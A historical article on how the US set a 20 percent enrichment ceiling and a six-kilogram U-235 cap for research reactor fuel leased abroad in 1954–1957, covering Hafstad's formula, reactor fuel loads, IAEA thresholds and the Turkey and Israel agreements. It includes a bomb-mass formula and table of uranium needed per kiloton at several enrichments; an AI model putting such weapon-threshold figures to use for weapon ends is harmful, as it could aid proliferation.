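# Enrichment ceilings and quantity caps on fuel in US research reactor agreements

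## Enriched uranium, research reactors and the US offer to share them (1953–1954)

In 1955 the United States began leasing enriched uranium to other countries as fuel for research reactors. The fuel could contain no more than 20 percent uranium-235, and no country could hold more than six kilograms of that isotope at a time. The United States relaxed both limits within a few years, and by the end of the decade it was exporting weapon-grade fuel. The enrichment limit returned from 1978 onward and still shapes policy on civilian reactors, but the limit on each country's quantity did not return. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that put country caps on advanced AI chips, limiting the computing power most countries could receive. The government abandoned that rule in May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026.

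### Uranium-235, enrichment and critical mass

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (U-238). These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. When a neutron strikes a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. U-238 mostly hinders this reaction, because only fast neutrons can split it and it more often slows neutrons down or absorbs them.

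A lump of uranium also loses neutrons through its surface. A bigger lump loses a smaller share of them, because volume grows faster than surface area. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings, and on its enrichment, the share of U-235 in the uranium. ("Enrichment" also means the industrial process that raises this share, and documents of the 1950s often call the share the "assay".) The critical mass falls as enrichment rises, because a neutron meets another U-235 nucleus sooner and is less likely to be lost on the way.

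*Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret 1954 report of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gives some figures for this. The AEC owned and controlled the country's enriched uranium, and Lawrence Hafstad, its director of reactor development, wrote the report. It estimates that below about 5 percent enrichment, not even an infinite mass of uranium could explode. Above that level, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls steeply as enrichment rises. By Hafstad's rough formula for a bomb with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, a designer would need about fifteen times as much uranium at 20 percent enrichment as at full enrichment. This is partly because fully enriched uranium has five times as much U-235 in each kilogram, and partly because, by the formula, a bomb at full enrichment needs only about a third as much U-235.

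Brown and Glaser explain in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats 20 percent enrichment as the threshold between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapon-grade uranium is typically enriched above 90 percent. The critical mass does not change abruptly at 20 percent. The threshold is a convention that did not yet exist in the summer of 1954.

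### What research reactors do, and why they used weapon-grade fuel

A research reactor produces neutrons, and its operators have no use for the heat. They put samples inside the core or let beams of neutrons out through the shielding. The Atomic Energy Commission report lists making radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, treating patients with neutron beams, studying the structure of solids, and testing how materials stand up to radiation. Most of this work depends chiefly on the flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second. The reactors that the US government had in mind for other countries would reach fluxes between 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>.

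Such a reactor needs little U-235 because it contains a moderator, a material such as water or graphite whose light atoms slow neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split U-235. A bomb cannot use slow neutrons because its chain reaction has to finish before the material blows itself apart. Natural uranium contains so little U-235 that ordinary water, which absorbs some neutrons, cannot serve as the moderator. The designer has to use graphite or costly heavy water, and a large core. With enriched fuel, ordinary water works and the core can be small. A small core concentrates its neutrons, so it reaches a high neutron flux at a low total power, and the reactor needs less cooling and less construction.

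American designers favoured two types of research reactor. The "water boiler" was a steel vessel holding a solution of enriched uranium sulphate, usually with less than one kilogram of U-235. The "swimming pool" held metal-clad fuel plates in a large tank of water, which served as moderator, coolant and radiation shield. By Hafstad's figures, a one-megawatt pool reactor cost about $500,000, excluding the building, site and fuel, and took eighteen months to build. The United States had by then built 19 research reactors, 15 of which were still running.

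The more advanced of these used uranium enriched to 93 percent, largely because of the design of their fuel plates. The plates contained a dilute alloy of uranium in aluminium, and cast alloys with more than 25 percent uranium had not worked well. At 93 percent enrichment, the dilute alloy held enough U-235, whereas at 10 to 20 percent the fuel elements would have had to be five to ten times as bulky, crowding the cooling-water channels. Uranium of this grade was also readily available, because US plants were already producing it for weapons.

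This raised few questions for use at home but more for use abroad. The core of the pool reactor at Oak Ridge held 2.4 kilograms of U-235, and the core of the 30-megawatt Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho held 4.6 kilograms. By Hafstad's formula, either amount, at 93 percent enrichment, was enough for one small bomb of the most economical design.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

Limits on exported reactor fuel were hardly an issue before 1954, because US law obstructed such exports. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the entire nuclear programme secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the AEC's system of classification and licensing effectively banned exports of nuclear material and technology and the release of sensitive data on industrial uses.

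One early exception began in September 1947, when the AEC started supplying foreign laboratories with small quantities of radioisotopes, the radioactive products of its reactors. According to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, a laboratory had to apply through official channels, report on its work every six months, and admit qualified scientists of any nationality. Krige treats this arrangement, in which the supplier shared a material and in return got to see what the recipient was doing with it, as the precedent for what followed.

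By 1953 secrecy was protecting less and less, as the Soviet Union had exploded a fission bomb in August 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower warned the United Nations General Assembly that the knowledge held by several nations would in time reach others, "possibly all others", according to the IAEA's text of the speech. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency, which would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. Krige recounts that Eisenhower's aides also wanted a contribution that the United States could easily spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match.

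The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* records that Moscow refused the offer, in a private note of 27 April 1954 and publicly in Pravda on 29 May, insisting both times that a ban on atomic weapons had to come first. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov raised a more awkward objection with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in Geneva that May. As Brown and Glaser summarise it, if many countries built nuclear power reactors, the world would have more fissile material from which to make weapons. Molotov was right about the physics, because in any reactor whose fuel contains U-238, some of that isotope captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs.

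Molotov was talking about power reactors, and US officials did distinguish these from research reactors. A US State Department planning paper said that research would probably involve quantities too small to be a serious military risk, whereas power stations would leave substantial amounts of material scattered around the world. That is a fair answer for research reactors as long as the quantities stay small, but it does not answer his objection to power reactors, to which the research programme was supposed to lead. Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, came close to conceding Molotov's point in September 1955. The Arms Control Association quotes him telling a State Department adviser that without effective international controls even India would go into the weapons business once it had some plutonium.

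### The policy of August 1954

The international agency was at least two years away, so Washington decided to deal with countries one at a time. The National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, set the terms in NSC 5431/1, a paper dated 13 August 1954. According to the Atomic Energy Commission report, which quotes the paper, the Council recommended that the United States earmark some U-235 "of less than weapon quality" for small reactors and other research abroad. It also recommended that the United States help selected countries build such reactors, but not pay for them.

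On 30 August, Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act, which permitted exports of nuclear material and technology to a country that promised not to use them for weapons. Section 123 of the Act required a formal agreement between the United States and the recipient, called an agreement for cooperation, which could include limits on fuel. The *Special Report on the U.S. Interim Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) states that the agreement had to be in place before construction began on any reactor that would use US material. The recipient would pay between $100,000 and several million dollars for the reactor and the fabrication of its fuel elements, plus running costs. The AEC would supply the uranium. By the start of December, the government had announced that it was setting aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material for the proposed international agency's programmes, according to the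 Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954).

### Why the United States made the offer

Propaganda was the most openly discussed motive inside the government. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, whose fallout reached Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At a National Security Council meeting that May, Eisenhower worried that the world would take Americans for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Atoms for Peace speech came three months before the test, so this episode cannot be part of its background, as Krige presents it, but the outcry does help to explain the hurry over research reactors in the summer of 1954. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) even proposes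 releasing news of peaceful projects just before and after weapons tests, so that the tests would attract less attention.

Rivalry with Moscow strengthened the motive for sharing, although officials differed in what they expected the Soviets to do. The Arms Control Association article attributes the end of strict secrecy largely to the fear that the Soviet Union would soon offer its own nuclear help and win over the developing world. The CIA's 9 August draft of *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954) called a rival Soviet offer to underdeveloped countries unlikely and predicted that Moscow would rely on propaganda.

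The CIA draft also warned against tying reactors to political commitments, because Eisenhower had presented the plan as a gift to mankind, and it expected the United States to gain mostly good will. It predicted that if Argentina and Brazil were the only Latin American countries to qualify, nearby countries would probably be alarmed, especially if the United States could not show that a research reactor added nothing to a country's military potential. Limiting the fuel would have been one way to show this, so a limit had a diplomatic use whether or not it could prevent a bomb.

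The United States also had commercial reasons for the offer. A country that wanted nuclear power would first need a research reactor to train its staff, and the firm that sold it one would be well placed to win the larger order later. At least ten American companies had announced an interest in the business by the time Hafstad wrote. Another reason was raw uranium, which the US weapons programme needed in large quantities. Krige points out that Belgium, Argentina and Brazil, all important suppliers, were among the first countries to sign agreements.

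Enriched fuel also gave the United States leverage over recipients, whether or not anyone planned it. A reactor burns up its U-235 and eventually needs more, and few countries could enrich uranium. Britain, France and Canada marketed power reactors that ran on natural uranium, which avoided this dependence. Krige tentatively suggests that the United States promoted enriched fuel partly because the accompanying safeguards gave it a right to monitor recipients. The engineering advantages would have favoured enriched fuel anyway, so the choice of fuel is weak evidence of intent.

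### Fuel "of less than weapon quality"

All of this depended on what counted as weapon quality uranium, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) acknowledged in its report that "there has been no official determination" of the enrichment at which uranium reaches that quality. The strictest reading would have ruled out all exports, because every working reactor contains a critical mass, and Hafstad noted that a runaway reactor might conceivably serve as a crude weapon. The 93 percent enriched fuel in American reactors clearly could not be exported. The Council had left the AEC to set a limit between those extremes.

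A supplier in this position can restrict both the quality and the quantity of fuel. An enrichment ceiling sets the highest enrichment at which it will provide fuel, and a quantity cap limits how much one recipient may hold or receive. A ceiling alone makes each kilogram less useful to a bomb-maker, but a country can keep accumulating fuel, and at any enrichment much above 5 percent a large enough stockpile would be enough for a bomb. A cap limits the stockpile, but it has to be lower at higher enrichments, and for weapon-grade uranium a safe amount would be less than one core of the kind running at Oak Ridge. The Council's recommendation, as Hafstad quotes it, covers quality with the undefined phrase. On quantity it asks only for "a reasonable amount", with no figure for the programme or for any one country.

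## How 20 percent and 31 kilograms were chosen (1954)

The National Security Council had asked for fuel "of less than weapon quality" without defining it, and Lawrence Hafstad had to turn the phrase into numbers that reactor designers could use. His draft, written some time between mid-August and October 1954, set an enrichment ceiling of 20 percent and a quantity cap that varied with enrichment. At 20 percent, the cap was 31 kilograms of uranium per country. The ceiling was a compromise between limiting the risk of bombs and preserving reactor performance, and the cap depended on a judgement about how small a bomb was worth preventing.

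### What counted as weapon quality

The strictest workable ceiling would have been about 5 percent, Hafstad's figure for the minimum enrichment at which uranium can explode. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from an international panel of independent experts on fissile materials, puts the minimum at about 6 percent. Hafstad regarded a ceiling at this level as extreme. Just above the minimum, uranium can explode only in masses far too large for a practical weapon.

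Hafstad had better grounds for 10 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, had reported that uranium of this enrichment was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Nobody could say at what higher enrichment a weapon became practical, so the real dividing line might have been well above 10 percent, but that was the highest level for which he had an assurance. He recommended that the AEC regard uranium up to 10 percent as "not of weapons quality" in any amount.

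Hafstad argued that for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could prevent a weapon by restricting how much a country received. The AEC report uses a different term for uranium in this range, calling it "not of weapons significance" as long as a country's total stayed within a formula. Hafstad then asked the AEC to accept both categories as meeting the Council's requirement. The Council had asked about the quality of the fuel, but under his proposal uranium at 20 percent would be acceptable because no country would have much of it.

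### The formula

Hafstad's formula gives the amount of uranium needed for a bomb with a yield of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT:

M = 2 / C<sup>1.7</sup>

M is the total mass of uranium in kilograms, and C is the enrichment as a fraction (0.2 for 20 percent). Multiplying M by C gives the mass of U-235. The formula is for the type of weapon that needs the least material. At 20 percent enrichment, C to the power of 1.7 is about 0.065, and 2 divided by 0.065 is about 31 kilograms.

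| Enrichment | Total uranium for one kiloton | U-235 in that uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100 kg | 10 kg |
| 15 percent | 50 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 20 percent | 31 kg | 6.2 kg |
| 93 percent | 2.3 kg | 2.1 kg |

By the formula, halving the enrichment from 20 to 10 percent more than triples the uranium needed. At 10 percent, a bomb-maker needs 60 percent more U-235 than at 20 percent and has to assemble a much bulkier device.

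The formula is an approximation that fails at low enrichments. At 5 percent it gives about 326 kilograms, although Hafstad himself estimated that no quantity would be enough. He acknowledged that the formula was of limited use in this range, and for 10 percent and below he relied on the assurance from Los Alamos instead. As a result, a country could hold any amount of uranium at 10 percent but only 85 kilograms at 11 percent, even though the physics changes smoothly between the two.

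The cap also had no safety margin, because it allowed a country to hold exactly as much uranium as the formula required for one bomb. Hafstad admitted that a country with its full allowance might in theory build a single one-kiloton weapon, but he thought this would take "the utmost ingenuity".

Hafstad also gave no rule for adding up stocks of different enrichments. If a country held 20 kilograms of fuel at 20 percent and 30 kilograms at 15 percent, each stock would be below its own limit, but together they would exceed the amount needed for a bomb under his formula. The agreements of 1955 avoided this problem with a flat cap of six kilograms of U-235, very close to the 6.2 kilograms allowed under his formula at 20 percent.

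### Why the ceiling was not 10 percent

Hafstad chose a ceiling of 20 percent for the sake of the reactors. A ceiling of 10 percent would have been simpler, because by his reasoning it would have needed no quantity cap.

Fuel of lower enrichment contains more U-238, which absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs extra U-235 to compensate. Each kilogram of U-235 comes with less than 0.1 kilograms of U-238 at 93 percent enrichment, 4 kilograms at 20 percent and 9 kilograms at 10 percent. Hafstad concluded in a preliminary analysis that a reactor on 20 percent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more U-235 than one on 93 percent fuel. Below 20 percent the requirement rose sharply in most designs, and at 10 percent it might be two or three times as high as at 93 percent.

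A reactor's power depends on how many nuclei split each second, which is roughly proportional to the neutron flux multiplied by the amount of U-235. With a quarter more U-235, the operator can keep the same power with a flux about a fifth lower, or keep the same flux and run at a quarter more power. Hafstad expected the extra power to need only minor changes to the cooling system. Doubling or tripling the power would cost far more, especially in a reactor designed for a flux above 10<sup>13</sup>.

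Hafstad's staff reworked three American reactors that used fuel plates to see how 20 percent fuel would affect the core loading, the amount of U-235 in a reactor fuelled to run. CP-5 was a heavy-water research reactor at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago.

| Reactor | Core loading at 93 percent | Core loading at 20 percent | Increase | Total uranium in the core at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
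| Materials Testing Reactor, Idaho | 4.6 kg | 5.75 kg | 25 percent | 29 kg |
| Pool reactor, Oak Ridge | 2.4 kg | 3.0 kg | 25 percent | 15 kg |
| CP-5, Argonne | 1.15 kg | 1.4 kg | 22 percent | 7 kg |

In the Materials Testing Reactor, the change lowered the average flux from 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> at the same power of 30 megawatts, a loss that few foreign laboratories starting from nothing would have noticed.

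The water boiler was an exception to the rule about 10 percent fuel. Its fuel was a solution, so its designers only had to dissolve more uranium in the same vessel, raising the concentration from 78 to 720 grams per litre. The 10 percent version needed 0.9 kilograms of U-235, almost the same as the 88 percent original, and its flux fell only from 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Countries content with a small training reactor could therefore have managed with a 10 percent ceiling. The higher ceiling mainly helped those that wanted a reactor with fuel plates and a higher flux.

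Together, the bomb and reactor figures support 20 percent more strongly than Hafstad's own argument did. At 93 percent, a one-kiloton bomb needed 2.1 kilograms of U-235, less than a single core of the Oak Ridge pool reactor contained. At 20 percent it needed 6.2 kilograms, enough for two cores. At 10 percent the formula gives 10 kilograms, but a core would need between 4.8 and 7.2 kilograms, so the bomb quantity would still be enough for two cores at most. Lowering the enrichment from 93 to 20 percent therefore more than doubled the number of cores a country could have before it held enough for a bomb, but lowering it further gained nothing by this measure. The remaining advantage of 10 percent was the assurance from Los Alamos that nobody could make a practical weapon from it.

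### New fuel plates and more plutonium

The United States was preparing to offer foreign customers uranium fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, but it had little experience with such fuel. No American reactor ran on it, so the designers had to invent the fuel.

To fit about five times as much uranium into each plate, Hafstad proposed replacing the cast alloys with uranium oxide and aluminium powders, pressed together and heated until they bonded. In the pool reactor's plates, this raised uranium's share of the fuel layer from 14 to 44 percent by weight. The redesign also thickened the fuel layer from 20 to 30 thousandths of an inch and thinned the metal cladding on each side from 20 to 15, so the plate stayed the same thickness. In the Materials Testing Reactor, the fuel layer more than doubled in thickness, and each fuel assembly had room for only 16 plates instead of 19.

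Hafstad based his confidence in the new material on limited tests. He recommended telling American reactor firms about the restriction so they could revise their designs, and he expected them to pay for most of this work. Reports of tests were still coming in a year later. Brown and Glaser quote the Oak Ridge physicist Alvin Weinberg, who told an international conference in Geneva in August 1955 that he had just received word of tests on sample 20 percent elements in two American reactors.

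Low-enriched fuel had another drawback, which the Atomic Energy Commission report lists in a table but does not discuss. It puts more U-238 in the core, so the reactor makes more plutonium. By the table's figures, the plutonium output of the Materials Testing Reactor would rise at least thirtyfold, from less than 0.02 grams a day to 0.6 grams. Running continuously, the reactor would make about 220 grams a year, so it would need more than 36 years to make 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA considers that the possibility of a bomb cannot be excluded. A one-megawatt pool reactor with the same output per megawatt would make only about 7 grams a year. For research reactors, then, the extra plutonium was a minor drawback compared with the benefit of eliminating weapon-grade fuel, though Molotov's warning about power reactors still applied.

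### The first 100 kilograms

Hafstad recommended that the AEC, with the president's approval, set aside 100 kilograms of U-235 for the whole programme, in uranium enriched to 20 percent or less. The AEC would lend the material, and the first delivery might be due in 1955. He did not expect the programme to take a significant amount of material or trained staff away from nuclear weapons.

He estimated that 100 kilograms, including fuel still being manufactured or processed, would supply "three to perhaps fifty" facilities. The range was wide because the facilities needed very different amounts of fuel. Besides reactors, he expected countries to build critical assemblies, in which researchers test arrangements of fuel at almost no power. The assemblies he had in mind would each need about 30 kilograms of U-235, in uranium enriched to 1 or 2 percent, so three would use nearly the whole allocation.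 Fifty facilities would have only two kilograms each, enough for small reactors but not for large ones.

The critical assemblies also show that Hafstad's cap restricted a country's uranium according to how useful it was for a bomb, not just how much U-235 it contained. A single assembly would contain almost five times as much U-235 as the 6.2 kilograms that a country could hold at 20 percent enrichment, but no cap applied to it because uranium enriched to 1 or 2 percent could not explode. If the AEC had distributed all 100 kilograms of the allocation at 20 percent, it would have filled the caps of 16 countries. Hafstad thought that the AEC could distribute most of it at 10 percent or less if necessary.

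The United States publicly set aside 100 kilograms for the proposed international agency, the same amount as Hafstad's figure. According to Physics Today's *Atoms for Peace Proposal*, the US delegate Henry Cabot Lodge told a United Nations committee on 15 November 1954 that the material would fuel experimental reactors built by the agency. Hafstad had planned his allocation for agreements with individual countries. Britain offered 20 kilograms the next day, and India then offered uranium and thorium ores, provided that nobody used them for military purposes. The Operations Coordinating Board recorded that officials were publicising the American contribution as concrete evidence of good faith, in reply to Soviet charges that the United States was weakening Eisenhower's original proposal.

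### Reactors that did not fit under the cap

By Hafstad's own figures, the 31-kilogram cap suited some research reactors much better than others. The Oak Ridge pool reactor would need 15 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, so a country could have one load in the core and another in reserve. At one megawatt, each load would last about 500 days. The Materials Testing Reactor would need 29 kilograms in the core alone, and a load would last only 32 days. To stay under the cap, a country with such a reactor would have to send each load away before the next one arrived. Yet Hafstad expected the programme to include reactors with fluxes up to 10<sup>14</sup>, and the Materials Testing Reactor was the only one of his redesigned examples that reached this level.

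Brown and Glaser conclude that the assumptions behind the plan were unrealistic. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very low-power reactors or critical assemblies. Instead, many preferred fuel at the maximum enrichment, partly because American firms sold several reactors abroad based on the Materials Testing Reactor. These reactors typically ran at about 5 megawatts, with 20 to 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in the core. Even one could bring a country to the limit, because used fuel stayed on site after refuelling and still counted towards the country's total. Germany and Japan, which soon had more than one facility under construction, would have exceeded it quickly.

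According to IPFM, the first exports complied with Hafstad's recommendation. But when the United States abandoned the 20 percent ceiling in 1958, his formula was no longer a practical limit. It would have allowed each country about two kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, too little to run any research reactor in the megawatt range.

### How well the bomb formula holds up

Hafstad did not explain where his formula came from, so Brown and Glaser compared it with their own calculations. They used Monte Carlo simulations, which follow the random paths of many neutrons, to find the critical mass of bare uranium metal at different enrichments. They then scaled these masses down and plotted them against Hafstad's curve. His amounts are a small and roughly constant fraction of the bare critical mass. For weapon-grade uranium, his formula gives 2.3 kilograms, less than a twentieth of the bare critical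 mass of about 50 kilograms.

A bomb can work with less than a bare critical mass if its designer compresses the uranium and surrounds it with a material that reflects neutrons back. Hafstad based his figures on a designer who does this extremely well. The formula describes what the best weapon designers of 1954 might have achieved, and a beginner would have needed far more uranium. The assumption is therefore cautious for a country building its first research reactor, which makes his remark about the utmost ingenuity more persuasive.

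Such a bomb would also waste nearly all its fuel. Brown and Glaser point out that its efficiency, the share of the material that splits, would be far below that of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. One kilogram of U-235 releases about 17 kilotons if every nucleus splits, so a one-kiloton explosion splits only about 60 grams. That is about 3 percent of the U-235 in Hafstad's bomb at 93 percent enrichment, and about 1 percent at 20 percent enrichment.

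The one-kiloton threshold was also cautious. The first nuclear weapons had yields of 15 to 20 kilotons, and by 1952 the United States had tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb. A one-kiloton bomb would have seemed weak to any army by comparison, but it would still have been about 100 times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs, so a government deciding whether to export reactor fuel had good reason to count it as a nuclear weapon. A higher threshold would have allowed a larger cap, which more reactors could have met.

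### The IAEA's larger numbers

IAEA inspectors now use a much larger amount, the "significant quantity", which the agency's glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of U-235. Hafstad's formula gives 6.2 kilograms of U-235 at 20 percent enrichment and 2.1 kilograms at 93 percent, so the IAEA's figure is between four and twelve times as high.

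Part of the gap arises because the numbers serve different purposes. Hafstad was deciding how much a country could safely receive. The IAEA, which sets no limit on what a country may hold, uses the significant quantity to plan inspections that can detect whether that much material has gone missing. The figure includes an allowance for losses in manufacturing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect plutonium facilities about twice as often, at member states' expense. The official quantities therefore reflect budgets as well as bomb physics, and they are weak evidence that Hafstad's limits were too strict.

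Hafstad and the IAEA disagree more deeply about uranium below 20 percent. The IAEA classes all LEU as "indirect use material", which a country would have to enrich further before it could make a bomb. It still assigns LEU a significant quantity, 75 kilograms of U-235, because a country with an enrichment plant could process it. At 19.75 percent, this amounts to about 380 kilograms of uranium, roughly twelve times Hafstad's cap. Brown and Glaser observe that his analysis "is not entirely consistent" with the IAEA's definition. Hafstad wanted a cap only because he thought a bomb could be made directly from 20 percent uranium, though with great difficulty.

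American officials disagreed about the same point when discussing the IAEA's categories in 1977. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a memorandum by two officials of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, encloses a State Department cable from October 1977. In it, the department preferred to draw the line between high and low enrichment at 10 percent but said the United States would accept 20 percent. It also proposed quantities of 25 and 75 kilograms. According to Shea and Smith, the proposed criteria did not come from a formal study. Their own staff favoured 20 percent, which the United States already used domestically, and objected that 75 kilograms looked too low for LEU because no quantity of it could be used directly in a bomb. Hafstad had made that claim only for uranium enriched up to 10 percent.

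The IAEA still uses a measure similar to Hafstad's formula in its accounting. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it calculates "effective kilograms" by multiplying the mass by the square of the enrichment. Like Hafstad's exponent of 1.7, this counts a kilogram of low-enriched uranium as much less than a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. The IAEA uses the unit for purposes such as deciding which sites count as nuclear facilities, but not to cap a country's holdings.

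In June 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel reopened the question of direct use in an analysis published in the journal Science. They were concerned about a new generation of power reactors that would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, in far larger amounts than research reactors need. According to IPFM's summary, uranium above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and several hundred to about 1,000 kilograms at 19.75 percent could match or exceed the 15-kiloton yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), said that the finding contradicted a widely held assumption. The finding is closer to the view of Hafstad, who had put the limit of safety at 10 percent and treated anything above it as a matter of quantity. The much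 larger amounts in the article do not refute his figure of 31 kilograms, which was for a yield one-fifteenth as large and the most economical design.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, rejected the article's conclusions. It argued that making a weapon would be highly complex, and even impossible with some types of fuel, and that the article proposed a review with a predetermined outcome, a limit of 10 to 12 percent. Both sides nevertheless wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the nuclear weapons stockpile, to assess the risk, according to NNSA (2025). In January 2025 the agency's administrator, Jill Hruby, announced plans to commission a study from the National Academies. IPFM reports that she listed the fuel's quantity, enrichment and form, and the type of reactor, among the factors that mattered.

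## Six kilograms per country: the first agreements and how the cap worked (1955–1957)

In 1955 the US government turned the two limits in Hafstad's secret paper into treaty language. It kept the 20 percent enrichment ceiling but replaced his sliding formula with a flat cap of six kilograms of American U-235 per country at a time. Under this cap, a government that seized all its American fuel would have enough for about one small bomb at most. The agreements also made an exception for used fuel so that larger research reactors could keep running. With this exception, a country could hold well over six kilograms.

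### Turkey and the summer of 1955

Turkey was the first country to complete negotiations under the new Atomic Energy Act, according to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955). Its officials initialled the agreement at the White House on 3 May 1955. The AEC would lease Turkey up to six kilograms of U-235, out of the 100 kilograms that Eisenhower had approved for research abroad. The Act gave Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy 30 days to examine each agreement before it could take effect. The catalogue entry for the State Department's *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses, agreement between United States and Turkey* (1955) records that the two governments signed on 10 June and that the agreement came into force the same day.

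Other agreements followed quickly. By 11 August, three days after a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy opened in Geneva, about twenty were in force. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) counted 36 by the end of June 1957, of which 29 covered research only, and gave six kilograms as the cap in most of the research agreements. At that date only two American-built reactors were running abroad, and the commission had licensed the export of eight more. For the first two years, then, the cap mostly applied to fuel that had not yet left the United States.

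### The terms of the US–Israel agreement

Israel signed its *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (United Nations, 1955) on 12 July 1955. The agreement's ten articles show how the cap worked with the other controls.

Under Article II, the AEC would lease Israel the enriched uranium for its research reactors, both the first load and the replacements. The United States would still own the material and have a right to its return. The Israeli government, as lessee, could authorise a university or a company to build and run a reactor, but it had to keep enough control over the fuel and the operation to honour the agreement.

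The same article sets both limits. The uranium "transferred by the Commission and in the custody of the Government of Israel" could not at any time exceed six kilograms of contained U-235, at a maximum enrichment of 20 percent. Three details of this wording mattered later. The cap applied to the amount Israel held, not the total it received, so Israel could use any number of fuel loads if it kept returning the old ones. The cap covered only uranium from the AEC. It also counted only U-235, so it did not restrict plutonium.

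As an exception to the limit, the AEC could supply any additional amount it judged necessary for "efficient and continuous operation" while used fuel was cooling in Israel or while fuel was in transit. The article gives no figure for this extra amount, only its purpose, which was "to make possible the maximum usefulness of the six (6) kilograms".

When fuel needed replacing, Israel had to return it to the AEC. Unless the two sides agreed otherwise, Israel could not alter the form or content of the used fuel before returning it. It therefore could not dissolve the fuel to extract the remaining uranium or the plutonium that had formed in it.

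Article VI made Israel responsible for its own safeguards, the measures to keep the material secure and in peaceful use. Israel had to keep records of the reactor's power and burn-up (the amount of fuel consumed) and report on both every year. If the AEC asked, Israel also had to let AEC representatives observe the leased material and the reactor "from time to time". The article does not mention unannounced visits, samples or measurements.

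Israel guaranteed in Article VII that it would not use any material or equipment from the United States for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for any other military purpose. It also promised not to pass any of this on to another country without the AEC's consent, which the AEC could give only if that country had its own agreement for cooperation. The text includes no penalty for breaking these promises.

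The agreement ran for five years, to 11 July 1960, and could be renewed. When it expired, Israel had to deliver all the leased fuel to a site in the United States at its own expense. This was the agreement's strictest term, but Washington did not insist on it when it had the chance. An extension made several months earlier was due to lapse on 11 April 1965, and the AEC submitted the next one too late for the 30-day review. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing record, *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg assured Congress at the end of April that Israel had promised to treat the material as still subject to the agreement. The return clause gave the United States a legal claim to the fuel, but both governments expected to renew the agreement.

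### Where the six kilograms came from

At 20 percent enrichment, 30 kilograms of uranium contains six kilograms of U-235. Hafstad's threshold for a one-kiloton bomb at that enrichment was 31 kilograms. The obvious explanation is that the AEC rounded his figure down, but this is an inference from the arithmetic. Neither Israel's agreement nor the White House announcement about Turkey explains the number, and Hafstad's paper was secret, so the recipients did not see the reasoning behind the limit.

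The cap may also reflect how much fuel reactors needed. Six kilograms is exactly two fuel loads for the Oak Ridge pool reactor as redesigned in the Atomic Energy Commission paper, the type American firms were most likely to sell. The two explanations are compatible, and officials may have liked the number partly because it met both requirements.

The flat six-kilogram limit was stricter than Hafstad's formula for any fuel below 20 percent enrichment. At 15 percent, it allowed 40 kilograms of uranium, while his formula would have allowed 50. At 10 percent, it allowed 60 kilograms, though he had thought uranium of that grade safe in any quantity. The difference was greatest for critical assemblies, which his cap had left unrestricted. One of them would have needed five times the U-235 that the standard clause allowed a country.

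The flat cap also removed an incentive to choose less enriched, and therefore safer, fuel. Under the formula, a country that accepted less enriched fuel could hold more U-235. Under the flat cap, it could hold six kilograms regardless of enrichment, and 20 percent fuel made better use of that allowance because a reactor needs less U-235 when there is less U-238 to absorb neutrons. In exchange, the AEC gained a rule that people could apply without knowing any bomb physics. Most customers did go on to prefer the maximum enrichment, but better reactor performance would explain that even without the cap.

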